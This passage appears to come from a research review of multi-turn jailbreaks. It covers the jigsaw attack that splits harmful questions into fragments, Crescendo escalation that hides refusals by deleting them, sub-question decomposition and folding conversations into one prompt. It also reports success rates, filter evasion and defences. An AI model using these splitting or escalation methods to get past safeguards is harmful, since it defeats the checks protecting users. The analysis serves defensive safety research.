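Splitting the question into too many pieces also caused trouble for more capable models. When the researchers sent each word in a separate turn, models sometimes answered only part of the question or failed to put it back together. The attack's success rate fell to 28.22% on Gemini, below the 37.81% for the whole question in one piece, and to 41.94% on GPT-4o. Laban and colleagues found similar losses on harmless tasks spread over several turns. The attacker has to split the request enough to avoid a refusal, but not so much that the model can't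 reassemble it. The range of splits that work should widen as models get better at long conversations.

### A warning in the system prompt

Yang and colleagues tested two short warnings in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer can place before a conversation. In one, they told the model that it was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong. In the other, they told it that it knew right from wrong even when a question came in fragments.

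Without a warning, the attack succeeded on 92% of questions. The general warning reduced this to 84% and the specific one to 76%. The general warning worked much better against two other attacks, reducing success from 88% to 38% for one that uses persuasive arguments and from 54% to 14% for one in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt. Telling the model to resist persuasion evidently helps little against split questions because they don't try to persuade it.

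The test was small, with only 50 questions from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so the three rates correspond to 46, 42 and 38 questions. The researchers tested only GPT-4, the model for which splitting mattered least. They also allowed up to 15 attempts per question and counted a single harmful answer as success, which can hide a large improvement. Suppose a warning cut the attacker's chance of success on a question from 60% to 20% per attempt. With 15 independent attempts, the attacker would still succeed at least once 96% of the time, and the question would count as a failure of the defence.

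The figures therefore show that a one-sentence warning won't stop a persistent attacker on GPT-4. They leave open how much it would reduce the harm from someone who tries once or twice, and whether it would have worked better on GPT-4o, where the main problem was recognising the split request. They also don't include a false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether the warnings made the model refuse harmless questions asked in pieces.

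### Retests on later models

The study later appeared at the 2025 COLM conference with the same average of 93.76%. Other researchers have since used the attack as a baseline for newer methods, including in *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026 and, on more recent models, in *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) in October. Both papers present attackers of their own, so the researchers had no particular reason to get the best out of a rival method. Largely the same team wrote both papers, so they amount to less than two independent replications.

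The October paper used all 520 AdvBench requests and 159 from another collection, HarmBench, with one attempt at each. Attacks took between ten and eleven turns on average. The table shows success per attempt. GPT-4o-mini judged the AdvBench attempts, and the classifier published with HarmBench judged the others.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 32.7% |
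| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.9% | 53.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The February figures for the first three models are within 1.5 points of these. That paper also tested gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, and found that the attack succeeded on 0.8% of AdvBench requests and 13.2% of HarmBench requests.

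The attack still works on some recent models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model from 2026, gave harmful answers about half the time. On HarmBench, the jigsaw script did better against it than any of the eleven other attacks Feng and colleagues used for comparison, several of which were newer or used a specially trained attacker model. When the researchers counted a harmful reply in any of the first ten turns, the model's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 47.9% to 76.2%. An output filter that checked only the last reply would therefore have missed the many conversations in which an early reply was harmful and the final one was harmless.

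OpenAI's newer models and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always withstood the attack. It succeeded against GPT-6 Astra on eight of AdvBench's 520 requests, or 1.5%. Several of these models reason in writing before they answer, so they may write out the joined question even when the attacker's rules keep it out of the reply. That would fit GPT-4o's behaviour when it could write the question out. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also resisted in this retest. Developers have also had two years to train against a published script that hardly varies, and a model that has learned to recognise the script might do worse against a new variation.

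Resistance to this attack doesn't imply resistance to others. On gpt-oss-120b, the jigsaw script reached 2.5% on HarmBench, while Crescendo reached 47.2%. The researchers' own attacker, trained separately against each model, reached between 38.4% and 80.5% on the last four models in the table. The two frontier-level models in the table, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, both come from OpenAI. The October paper gives no jigsaw results for any Gemini model or for Anthropic's models larger than Haiku, the company's small model.

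### Why the old and new figures differ

GPT-4o is the only model that appears in both the 2024 study and the October retest, and the attack's success rate against it fell from 66.81% to about 1%. The retest used different requests, and to save money, Feng and colleagues split them with GPT-4o-mini instead of the original study's GPT-4. But the same prepared fragments succeeded in more than half of the attempts against GPT-4.1-mini, so poor splitting can't explain a drop this large. A strict judge can't explain it either, since the most lenient of three judges put GPT-4o's rate at 2.3% and 3.8% on the two collections. A plausible cause is a change in the model behind the name "GPT-4o". OpenAI may have updated its refusal training or added a filter, but the published results don't show which.

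For other models, the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. The October paper also scored the replies with Qwen3 Guard, a moderation model that decides whether a text is unsafe. On AdvBench, Qwen3 Guard counted 87.9% of the attacks on Qwen2.5-3B as successes, while GPT-4o-mini, which was asked whether the reply satisfied the request, counted 21.9%. The two figures were 82.1% and 35.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 73.1% and 57.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The gap is smaller for more capable models, which would be expected if weak models often joined the fragments badly and produced unsafe text that didn't answer the question. But Qwen3 Guard also counted successes more readily for most of the other attacks, so failed reassembly is probably only part of the reason.

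The 2024 results were judged by Llama Guard, which is also a moderation model, so some of those successes might not count as successes under a stricter judge. Llama-3.1-8B's 82.1% under Qwen3 Guard is close to the 86.88% that Yang and colleagues reported for its larger relative, and it fell by more than half under a stricter judge. The check against human ratings limits this doubt, and agreement was good for GPT-4o. Agreement was weakest for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, whose very high rates deserve the most caution.

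In the February paper, Feng and colleagues took the AdvBench requests on which the attack had beaten Llama-3.1-8B and tried the same scripts on GPT-4.1-mini. The scripts succeeded 58.6% of the time, practically the same as the 58.7% for all requests, so success on Llama did not help predict success on GPT-4.1-mini. If some requests were easier to get past any model, the first figure should have been clearly higher. For these two models, at least, the outcome seems to depend on how each model handles a particular set of fragments, which makes it risky to predict a new model's behaviour from an older one's.

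## The same request sent whole and in pieces

Comparisons of single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks usually use different text for each. *MultiBreak* (2026), for example, compared multi-turn attacks with single-turn prompts that had the same harmful aims but were written by a separate model. The multi-turn attacks did better, but they may have been better written. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that there has been little systematic comparison of multi-turn attacks under fixed conditions. A cleaner experiment keeps the words the same and changes only where the text is split into messages, so that wording can't explain a change in the success rate.

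As part of their jigsaw trial, Yang and colleagues compared the same request sent whole and in pieces. Splitting it had a large effect on GPT-4o and almost none on Llama. Other studies focus entirely on this comparison, using harmful and harmless requests. The harmless requests help researchers tell whether a model refused or failed to put the pieces together.

Even in this design, the two versions differ in more than their message boundaries, because the divided version also contains the model's replies between the pieces.

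### A coded request in two formats

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, built a collection in which every request exists both as a single message and split across several turns. They disguised the requests with a code that replaces sensitive words with innocent ones. In their harmless example, "write an academic paper" becomes "build an interesting birdhouse", and a key gives the meanings of "build" ("write"), "interesting" ("academic") and "birdhouse" ("paper"). They also instruct the model to decode the sentence and answer it, and suggest a first step for the answer. They used a code because the models almost never answered plain requests in either format in early tests, and because gradual escalation becomes a different attack when sent as one message.

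In the whole format, one message contains the key, the coded sentence and the instructions. In the divided format, each entry of the key gets its own turn, and the last message contains the coded sentence and the instructions, so the model has to retrieve the key from the earlier turns. The divided format closely resembles the jigsaw attack, but each sensitive word appears intact next to its substitute, so a filter that reads one message at a time can still find it.

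The researchers tested 382 of the collection's 4,136 harmful requests on eight models from 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, the three Claude 3 models and two Llama 3 models. They read the replies themselves and recorded whether the model had complied and whether it had understood the request. A refusal counted as understanding. They left out cases where they couldn't tell whether the attack had worked. For some requests, they also asked the model to write its answer in a letter-shift cipher.

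| Requests counted | Success when whole | Success when divided |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21.0% | 24.1% |
| Those the model understood | 28.7% | 36.1% |
| Understood, answer in plain text | 22.9% | 26.7% |
| Understood, answer in cipher | 38.6% | 54.1% |

The overall difference of 3.1 points is too small to mean much. With at most 382 requests in each format, the margin of error is about six points either way if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Both formats used the same requests, which probably narrows the margin a little.

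The difference grows to 7.4 points among requests the model understood. Most of the models understood fewer requests in the divided version. GPT-4 understood 77.1% of whole requests and 58.6% of divided ones, and the smaller Llama model 67.4% and 47.8%. (GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet did somewhat better with the divided version.) Failures to reassemble the request therefore hide part of any advantage the attacker gains by dividing it. The 7.4-point difference doesn't compare quite the same requests, though, since a model may understand a request in only one format. Among requests that a model understood in both formats, Gibbs and colleagues found that most of the attacks that worked in only one format worked in the divided one.

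In the last two rows of the table, however, division added 3.8 points when the answer was to be in plain text and 15.5 points when it was to be in cipher, so most of the advantage came from requests that also asked for an answer in cipher. In a jigsaw attack, the attacker asks for a plain-text answer, so the 3.8-point figure is the better guide to how much division helps.

### Attacks that worked in only one format

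Average success rates can hide attacks that work in only one format. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when divided, so testing with whole requests alone would have missed them. Another 8.3% worked only when whole. Of the successful attacks on GPT-3.5, a third worked only when whole and none worked only when divided. GPT-3.5 understood just 16.7% of the divided requests, so divided attacks often failed because it couldn't follow them.

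Gibbs and colleagues ran each request only once in each format, and they acknowledge that chance could explain some of the differences. It could explain many of them. Suppose a request has a 50% chance of success every time, whatever the format. If someone sends it once whole and once in pieces, it has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once and a 50% chance of succeeding exactly once. Two thirds of the requests that succeed at least once would then work in only one format, even though the format made no difference. The finding that half the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus worked in only one format is therefore weak evidence that format matters.

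The imbalance between 41.7% and 8.3% is better evidence, because chance should favour both formats equally. But there were only about 48 requests per model on average. The percentages fit either five attacks against one, out of twelve successes, or ten against two, out of twenty-four. If the formats were equally effective, an imbalance at least that large would occur about 22% of the time in the first case and about 4% in the second. The result for this model is suggestive, but settling the question would require running each request many times in both formats.

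### Two filters and the same coded requests

The researchers then ran the coded requests through two filters. One was NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA. The other was their own judge, a language model instructed to sort each message into a harmless category or one of four harmful ones. Each filter ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and read each message either alone or with the conversation so far. If a filter flagged any message, the whole conversation counted as blocked.

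To measure false positives, the researchers used harmless requests in the same code, also split across several turns. Some, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse, contained alarming words.

| Filter | Divided attacks missed, no history | Divided attacks missed, with history | Whole attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
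| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% | 50% | 0% | 1.7% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 51.8% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Own judge, GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 27.2% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| Own judge, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

With GPT-3.5, both filters missed more of the divided attacks when they were given the whole conversation. NeMo's miss rate rose from 45.5% to 62.2%, and the judge's more than tripled. The weak model apparently couldn't use the history to decode the request, and the extra text may have drawn attention away from the suspicious words in the newest message.

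With GPT-4, no divided attack got past either filter, with or without the conversation history. The history had no room to improve the result, so the trial can't show whether a capable filter benefits from reading the whole conversation. The filters could catch the attacks one message at a time because the key contained the sensitive words intact, whereas a jigsaw attack breaks them into fragments.

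NeMo's perfect record with GPT-4 is weak evidence that it can detect harm, since it also flagged 96.1% of the harmless coded requests. Its instructions were to block "garbled language", which probably describes a sentence full of substituted words, so the code itself seems to have triggered the flags. The researchers' own judge, with a false-positive rate of 2.1%, distinguished harmful from harmless uses of the code. But it still relied partly on vocabulary, since it flagged more than a third of the harmless requests that contained alarming words.

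The GPT-4 filters caught every divided attack but missed some of the whole ones, 51.8% in NeMo's case and 14.1% in the judge's. This is the strangest result, because a whole attack shows the filter all the evidence at once. But a divided attack gives the filter many chances to flag something, and one flag is enough. A sensitive word may also stand out more alone in a short message than in a long block of instructions. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that both filters often relied on shortcuts such as harmful-looking words. If so, they caught the divided attacks without piecing the requests together. Newer filters trained specifically on conversations are a better test of whether a filter can piece a divided request together.

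### Folding a conversation into one prompt

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported in *One-Shot is Enough*, a paper from the ACL conference, that joining the pieces of a divided request into a single prompt often makes the attack stronger. They started with 537 conversations in which professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had broken a model's defences. They deleted the model's replies and put the user's messages into one prompt, as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short computer program. They added a standard instruction to answer every item in order. For comparison, they also ran the original conversations on the same models.

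An automated judge scored each final answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a successful attack. The researchers chose that threshold because it agreed best with the verdicts of two human experts. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Program | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
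| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 17.5 points, from 71.5% to 89.0% on GPT-4o, but this compares the best of three folded prompts with a single run of the original conversation. Running the original three times would also have raised its success rate. Taken one format at a time, folding raised the success rate in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six, with an average gain of less than two points. All three formats raised the success rate on Mistral and lowered it on Llama.

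Folding also reduced the share of answers with the maximum harmfulness score in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini, that share fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%, depending on the format. Ha and colleagues list the best-of-three measure among their limitations, since a real attacker may not be able to pick the best format every time.

The same problem affects their filter result. They conclude that folded prompts get past filters more easily, but this holds only when they count the best of the three formats for each conversation. Llama Guard 3, the filter they tested, missed 66.1% of the original conversations and between 56.6% and 58.5% of the folded prompts in any one format. On these figures, an attacker with a single attempt would be more likely to get past the filter by keeping the separate turns. *Defensive M2S* (2026) has since proposed training filters on folded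 conversations to save computation.

### Why joining and dividing can both help

The two studies changed different things, which may explain why one found a modest advantage for divided requests and the other often found an advantage for joined ones. Gibbs and colleagues kept the user's words the same, while Ha and colleagues removed the model's replies and added instructions that may be effective on their own. These instructions tell the model to answer every item and not to repeat the questions. Yang and colleagues found that such rules can account for most of a jailbreak's success on some models. The program format also disguises the request as computer code, which can make a model less likely to recognize harm. To separate these effects, researchers would have to send the same messages in one prompt without the added instructions or formatting.

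All 537 conversations had already worked against some model, so a person had found a persuasive sequence of messages, perhaps after several false starts. Folding preserves that sequence. The experiment therefore shows that the finished text often works without the turns, but not that the attacker could have written it without seeing the model's reaction to each message.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes two possible explanations for these attacks. One is accumulation, meaning that a long history weakens safety behaviour whatever it contains. The other is organisation, meaning that the attacks work because of how their content is arranged. Folding a conversation into a single prompt removes the model's replies, which shortens the text by about 60%, but keeps the user's messages in order. If organisation matters more, many attacks should survive folding, and many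 did. According to Ha and colleagues, one exception was telling the model to continue from its refusal, which seemed to depend on having several turns because a single prompt contains no refusal to continue from. Irrelevant instructions that distract the model became more effective when everything was sent at once.

The results differ most for GPT-4o. Putting jigsaw fragments into one message cut the attack's success rate to about a sixth, while combining the turns of human attackers' conversations into one message raised it in two of three formats. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and their content certainly differed. The human attackers used pretexts, distractions and polite framing, which remain when the turns are put in a list. A jigsaw attack has little of this and depends more on keeping the parts of the question apart. Neither study shows that single-message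 or multi-turn attacks are generally more dangerous, so developers have to test both.

### Harmless instructions in pieces

Models can also fail to combine the pieces of a request when they have no reason to refuse it, as Laban and colleagues showed with ordinary tasks. In one of their original instructions, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. The divided version opens with the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later message adds one fact, such as the melting rate or the target of 60. A language model proposed how to split each instruction, and the researchers checked and edited every split. They prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks. Another model then simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and adjusting its wording to fit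 the conversation.

The first piece always states the goal, so the model has something to answer straight away. But in jigsaw attacks, the goal may remain unclear until the last fragment. This is one reason not to apply the average loss of 39% directly to them.

Splitting an instruction into natural messages requires rewording it. The control, which sent the reworded pieces together, showed that rewording had little effect on average, although it lowered the three weakest models' performance by 8% to 14%. The control can also reveal a loss that comparing only the original and divided instructions would miss. In *SCB* (2026), a similar test of models that listen and speak, GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% on the original instructions, 76.6% when the reworded pieces came separately, and 81.6% when they came together. The rewording had made the task easier, but part of that gain was lost when the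 pieces were sent separately. The four commercial speech systems scored between 5.0 and 25.3 points lower when the pieces came separately than when they came together.

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. They measured ability by a model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile), which fell by only about 16% when they divided the instructions. The gap between the better and worse runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles), their measure of reliability, more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. For an attacker who can start again, one failed reassembly is therefore weak evidence that the next will fail. The variation also weakens the single-run results of Gibbs and colleagues, because a model's behaviour is likely to vary most when a request is divided.

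In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers divided 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces. Splitting an instruction in two sharply reduced reliability, and splitting it further made little difference. Repeating all the earlier pieces in each new message helped less than a single recap at the end. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 out of 100 with divided instructions, 65.3 with this repetition and 90.9 when it received all the pieces together at the start.

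Newer models have improved a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team had repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onwards. The loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming. *Found in Conversation* describes a training method that removed most of the loss on arithmetic problems in five small open models. One copy of the model receives the whole instruction and acts as teacher, while another receives the pieces and learns to give the same answer. Because both are copies of the same model, it must already have had the ability to solve the problems.

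The same training method might also be useful for safety. If a model refuses a request sent whole, a copy of the model that receives the request in pieces could learn to imitate the refusal.

### Signs of distress, together or apart

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, November 2026) tested whether recent models react differently to the same worrying information when it arrives over many turns. The study involved no attackers. In its 21-turn conversation, a user asks for help with everyday tasks and, in each of nine scenarios, also mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs appear either together in the last message or one at a time, in every fifth message. Two mental health support workers decided how strongly an assistant should respond in each case, and the table shows how often the last reply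 met their standard.

| Model | Signs together | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |

The support workers' expectations were nearly the same for both formats. The researchers ran each scenario 30 or 100 times per format, which gives much firmer evidence than a single run. They had lightly edited the combined messages so they would read naturally. When they repeated the test with the exact words of the separate remarks, all six models still responded more weakly to the spread-out version.

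Peart and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues that had a similar result. Three assistants responded appropriately to signs of suicide risk in 87.5% of cases when one prompt combined the messages, and in 50.0% when the same messages formed a five-turn conversation. But the experiment had the same weakness as the folded jailbreaks. The instructions changed along with the format, because the combined prompt also told the assistant to consider all the earlier statements.

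The newer study scores only the reply at turn 21, so a model that suggested getting help at turn 16 and didn't repeat the suggestion would get no credit for it. The models also ran with reasoning turned off and no system prompt, so the products people use may behave differently.

In the jigsaw retests, GPT-5.4 almost never answered an attack, yet GPT-5.5, a closely related model, rarely responded adequately to signs of distress spread over a conversation. The tests differ in their last message, which in a jigsaw attack has to tell the model to join the earlier fragments and so directs it to exactly the text it needs to judge. A user who mentions poor sleep in one message and missed meals in another gives no such instruction, so the model has to connect the remarks unprompted.

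## How gradual escalation differs

In gradual escalation, each message is a complete and fairly ordinary request, and the last one asks the model to go slightly further with something it has just written. A jigsaw attack instead splits one request into fragments and ends with a message that tells the model to go back to them. Researchers usually call both attacks "multi-turn jailbreaks", but many of their experiments used only escalation, so the findings may not hold for split requests.

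### Crescendo

Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described the best-known version, which they named Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker opens with a general question related to the forbidden subject, then picks something out of the reply and asks for more about it. After a few rounds, the model writes what it would have refused to write at the start. With the toy assistant, a user might ask about fruit desserts, get a list that includes blueberry pie, and then ask about "that one" without ever typing "blueberry".

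The researchers compare gradual escalation to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. They also suggest a more mechanical reason: language models tend to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves.

The researchers first tried the attack by hand, on ten tasks and seven chat systems and models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, with at most four attempts per task. In two of those successes, both on Gemini, an output filter activated after the model had complied, and they confirmed the jailbreak through an interface without the filter.

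They then automated the attack. GPT-4 played the attacker for up to ten turns, reading each reply before writing the next message. When the target refused, the program deleted the refused message from the conversation and tried another wording. On 50 AdvBench requests, with ten runs of each, 56.2% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten runs succeeded for 98% of requests against GPT-4 and 100% against Gemini Pro. The paper reports a 29–61% advantage over rival attacks on GPT-4, but those figures are relative to Crescendo's success rate. The difference was 16 to 34 percentage points.

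### What the model's own replies contribute

Russinovich and colleagues also analyzed a short attack with a mild goal: getting Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked about swearing in general, the second asked about the particular word, and the third asked for a paragraph using "it", meaning that word. The researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure", which usually meant it would comply.

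That probability was 99.9% after all three messages and 17.3% without the first message. It dropped below 1% when the third message used the word's usual euphemism instead of "it", with the rest of the conversation unchanged. The attack depended on the model's earlier text to identify the forbidden thing.

In a further test, the researchers put the model's last reply before the final request back into the conversation one sentence at a time. Compliance became more likely as they added sentences, except for those in which the model noted that the word was controversial. The likelihood of compliance still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence. The test used a single example on one model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to what follows.

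A jigsaw attack gets nothing comparable from the intermediate replies, which only acknowledge the fragments. It also seems less sensitive to explicit words. When Yang and colleagues put each sensitive word in its own turn without splitting it, GPT-4o still answered more than half the time.

### The attacks side by side

The table adds sub-question decomposition, in which the attacker replaces the harmful question with complete, harmless-looking ones.

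| | Jigsaw attack | Gradual escalation | Sub-question decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the full request exist in words? | Yes, in pieces across the user's messages | Often not; the last message may only point to an earlier reply | Only in the attacker's own notes |
| What do the earlier replies contribute? | Nothing but acknowledgements | Material for the next request | Parts of the answer |
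| Does the attacker adapt? | No, the script is fixed | Yes, after each reply | Not necessarily; the questions can be prepared in advance |
| Where does harm first become visible? | In the user's messages, once the last fragment arrives | Somewhere along the way, often in a reply | In the combined answers |
| What must the model be able to do? | Hold the fragments and join them correctly | Follow a conversation | Answer ordinary questions, and sometimes combine the answers |
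| What could a defender reconstruct? | The exact question | A change of direction | A set of topics that suggests a purpose |

The last row matters most for filters. A filter can recover one exact question from a jigsaw transcript and evaluate it like any other, but an escalating conversation may contain no such question. A filter that reads the whole conversation can detect that it has moved from desserts in general to one particular pie, but many harmless conversations narrow in the same way. The filter has to determine how much narrowing is too much, which is harder than joining four strings.

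When Crescendo deletes a refused message, it also removes evidence of the refusal from the conversation history. A filter that reads only this history on the next attempt can't take the refusal into account. A provider that logs every request would still have the failed attempts, and several near-identical conversations that each included a refusal would be a useful warning sign.

Escalation is probably considerably more effective when the attacker adapts to the model's replies. The survey *SoK* compared three versions of one attack system, X-Teaming, each limited to seven turns. On GPT-4o, the version that followed a fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests, the one that used a simple scoring rule to choose among several plans succeeded on 64%, and the one that had a language model reconsider the plan in light of the whole exchange succeeded on 82%. Across four models, the third version beat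 the first by 20 to 28 percentage points. The fixed version also had only one plan, so these figures may overstate what adapting adds. Still, an attacker who can respond to a refusal has an obvious advantage over one following a script, which may partly explain why Crescendo did so much better than the jigsaw script against gpt-oss-120b in the 2026 retests.

### Harmless questions that add up

In *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested splitting harmful requests into sub-questions within a single conversation. They replaced each of AdvBench's 520 requests with about two milder questions, written by the researchers or GPT-4. Some of these questions took a cautionary angle or reversed the request's purpose. In the last turn, the user asked the model to combine or reverse its earlier answers.

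GPT-4 then judged whether each conversation as a whole was harmful. The ranges in the last column of the table cover the two sets of questions.

| Model | Original request, asked directly | Sub-questions in one message | Sub-questions over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 47.6–56.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 9.6% | 38.3–39.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 12.9% | 49.2–74.4% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 22.8–62.3% |
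| Gemini Pro | 0.6% | 21.7% | 81.0–83.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that splitting a request across turns creates a weakness beyond the effect of rewording it. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The judge was instructed to assess whether the text was harmful in general, with no mention of the original request, so a conversation could count as harmful without giving the attacker what they wanted. A longer conversation also contains more text that a judge could flag. Llama Guard classified only 3.8% to 19.7% of the same multi-turn conversations as unsafe.

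In gradual escalation, as in a jigsaw attack, the model combines the pieces. But here the pieces are its own earlier answers, each to a question that made sense by itself. Most of the harm appears in the final reply, so an output filter has a chance to catch it, unlike when the user combines the answers privately.

### Two kinds of jigsaw

*Structured Multi-step Jailbreaking under a Hamiltonian Generative Formulation*, a 2026 ICML paper, also likens sub-question decomposition to a puzzle. Its method is inspired by the "Spilsbury puzzle", named after the London mapmaker often credited with the first jigsaws, and its plain-language summary compares each harmless question to a small puzzle piece. The method splits one harmful query into harmless sub-questions, uses a geometric model to put them in a smooth order, and wraps them in a shared story so that they sound natural together. The combined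 answers provide what the original query asked for.

Yang and colleagues split a question into fragments, such as "blue" and "berry". The attack in the ICML paper uses whole questions, like the ones about pastry, filling and oven temperature, whose replies together form an answer.

A defence that stops "jigsaw" attacks won't necessarily stop attacks that use harmless sub-questions, though a reader could easily assume it does. A filter that joins fragments would recover the blueberry question, but it would find nothing to join in three sensible questions about baking. Making the model restate the request, which helped GPT-4o refuse split questions, would only produce three more harmless questions. A reader could also make the opposite mistake and apply Glukhov and colleagues' pessimism about sub-questions to fragments.

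### Where the jigsaw attack falls among 45 methods

*SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge", is the most thorough attempt so far to sort these attacks. Its researchers searched the literature up to August 2026 and kept 45 attack methods that use at least two exchanges or several coordinated conversations. Payload splitting within one message is therefore excluded. They classified the methods along four dimensions, and a method can belong to more than one:

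- *Dialogue escalation* uses earlier turns to shape how the model interprets later ones.
- *Strategy refinement* plans or revises the route to the goal.
- *Trajectory branching* explores several related conversations and uses what one reveals to steer the others.
- *Session splitting* divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the results outside them.

The jigsaw attack and *Speak Out of Turn* get only the dialogue-escalation label. Crescendo gets that label too, plus strategy refinement because it adapts. The dialogue-escalation label is odd for the jigsaw attack, in which nothing escalates. And because 40 of the 45 methods have this label, sharing it with Crescendo is weak evidence that the two attacks work alike.

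*SoK* puts the jigsaw attack under dialogue escalation, in a subgroup for task decomposition. The subgroup's definition includes harmless sub-queries whose partial outputs add up. This fits Zhou and colleagues' method well but the jigsaw attack less well, because a fragment such as "berry" is not a sub-query and has no useful output. The classification is more informative about detection. It lists the jigsaw attack as a fixed template that runs in one conversation and that a monitor can recognise only by reading the whole conversation, which agrees with the argument from the pie example.

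### Arrangement or length

*SoK* also reports experiments on whether escalation works because of how the turns are arranged or only because the conversation is longer. In the first, the researchers put 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways: asking directly, repeating a refused request up to ten times with small changes of wording, or starting from safe, related topics and building up to the request within ten turns.

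Repetition added only 2 to 6 points to the success rate of asking directly, while escalation did 35 to 59 points better than repetition. On GPT-4o, for instance, asking directly succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and escalation 71%. But repetition is a weak control for length because it fills the conversation with refusals, and a model that has just refused nine times may well be more likely to refuse again. A harmless conversation of the same length would have been a fairer comparison.

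The second experiment came closer to this. Before each of 50 AdvBench questions, the researchers asked a series of other questions drawn from a collection graded by harmfulness. The series either grew steadily more harmful, stayed at a low level of harm or came in random order, and every series had the same number of turns.

| Model | Steadily rising | Low level throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
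| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

*SoK* describes the rising order as the strongest on all models, but on three of the seven it only tied with one of the alternatives. On ChatGLM, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, it led the better alternative by eight percentage points or less, or at most four questions out of 50. Only Llama 3 shows a large advantage over both. Across the seven models, the rising order averaged 89%, the low-level series 77% and the random order 60%. Arrangement evidently matters, since the same number of turns can produce very different results. Still, a conversation that never escalates can work nearly as well on many of these older models.

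The results also depend on details that are hard to predict. In another test on Llama 3, the researchers varied only how they distributed the same total rise in harmfulness over four steps, and the success rate ranged from 20% to 96%.

None of these experiments used fragments. Length is unlikely to explain the jigsaw attack's success, since its messages are mostly a few words long. When Yang and colleagues lengthened the conversation by giving every word its own turn, the attack became less successful on Gemini and GPT-4o. Order matters in a jigsaw attack because fragments joined in the wrong order don't form the question. *SoK* does not estimate this effect, which is different from the effect of a gradual rise in harmfulness.

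### Harm that registers as harmless

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for an explanation in the internal activity of two versions of Llama 3 8B: the standard model and one with extra training known as circuit breakers. This training disrupts that activity when the model starts to generate harmful text. In earlier tests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%. But automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the standard one.

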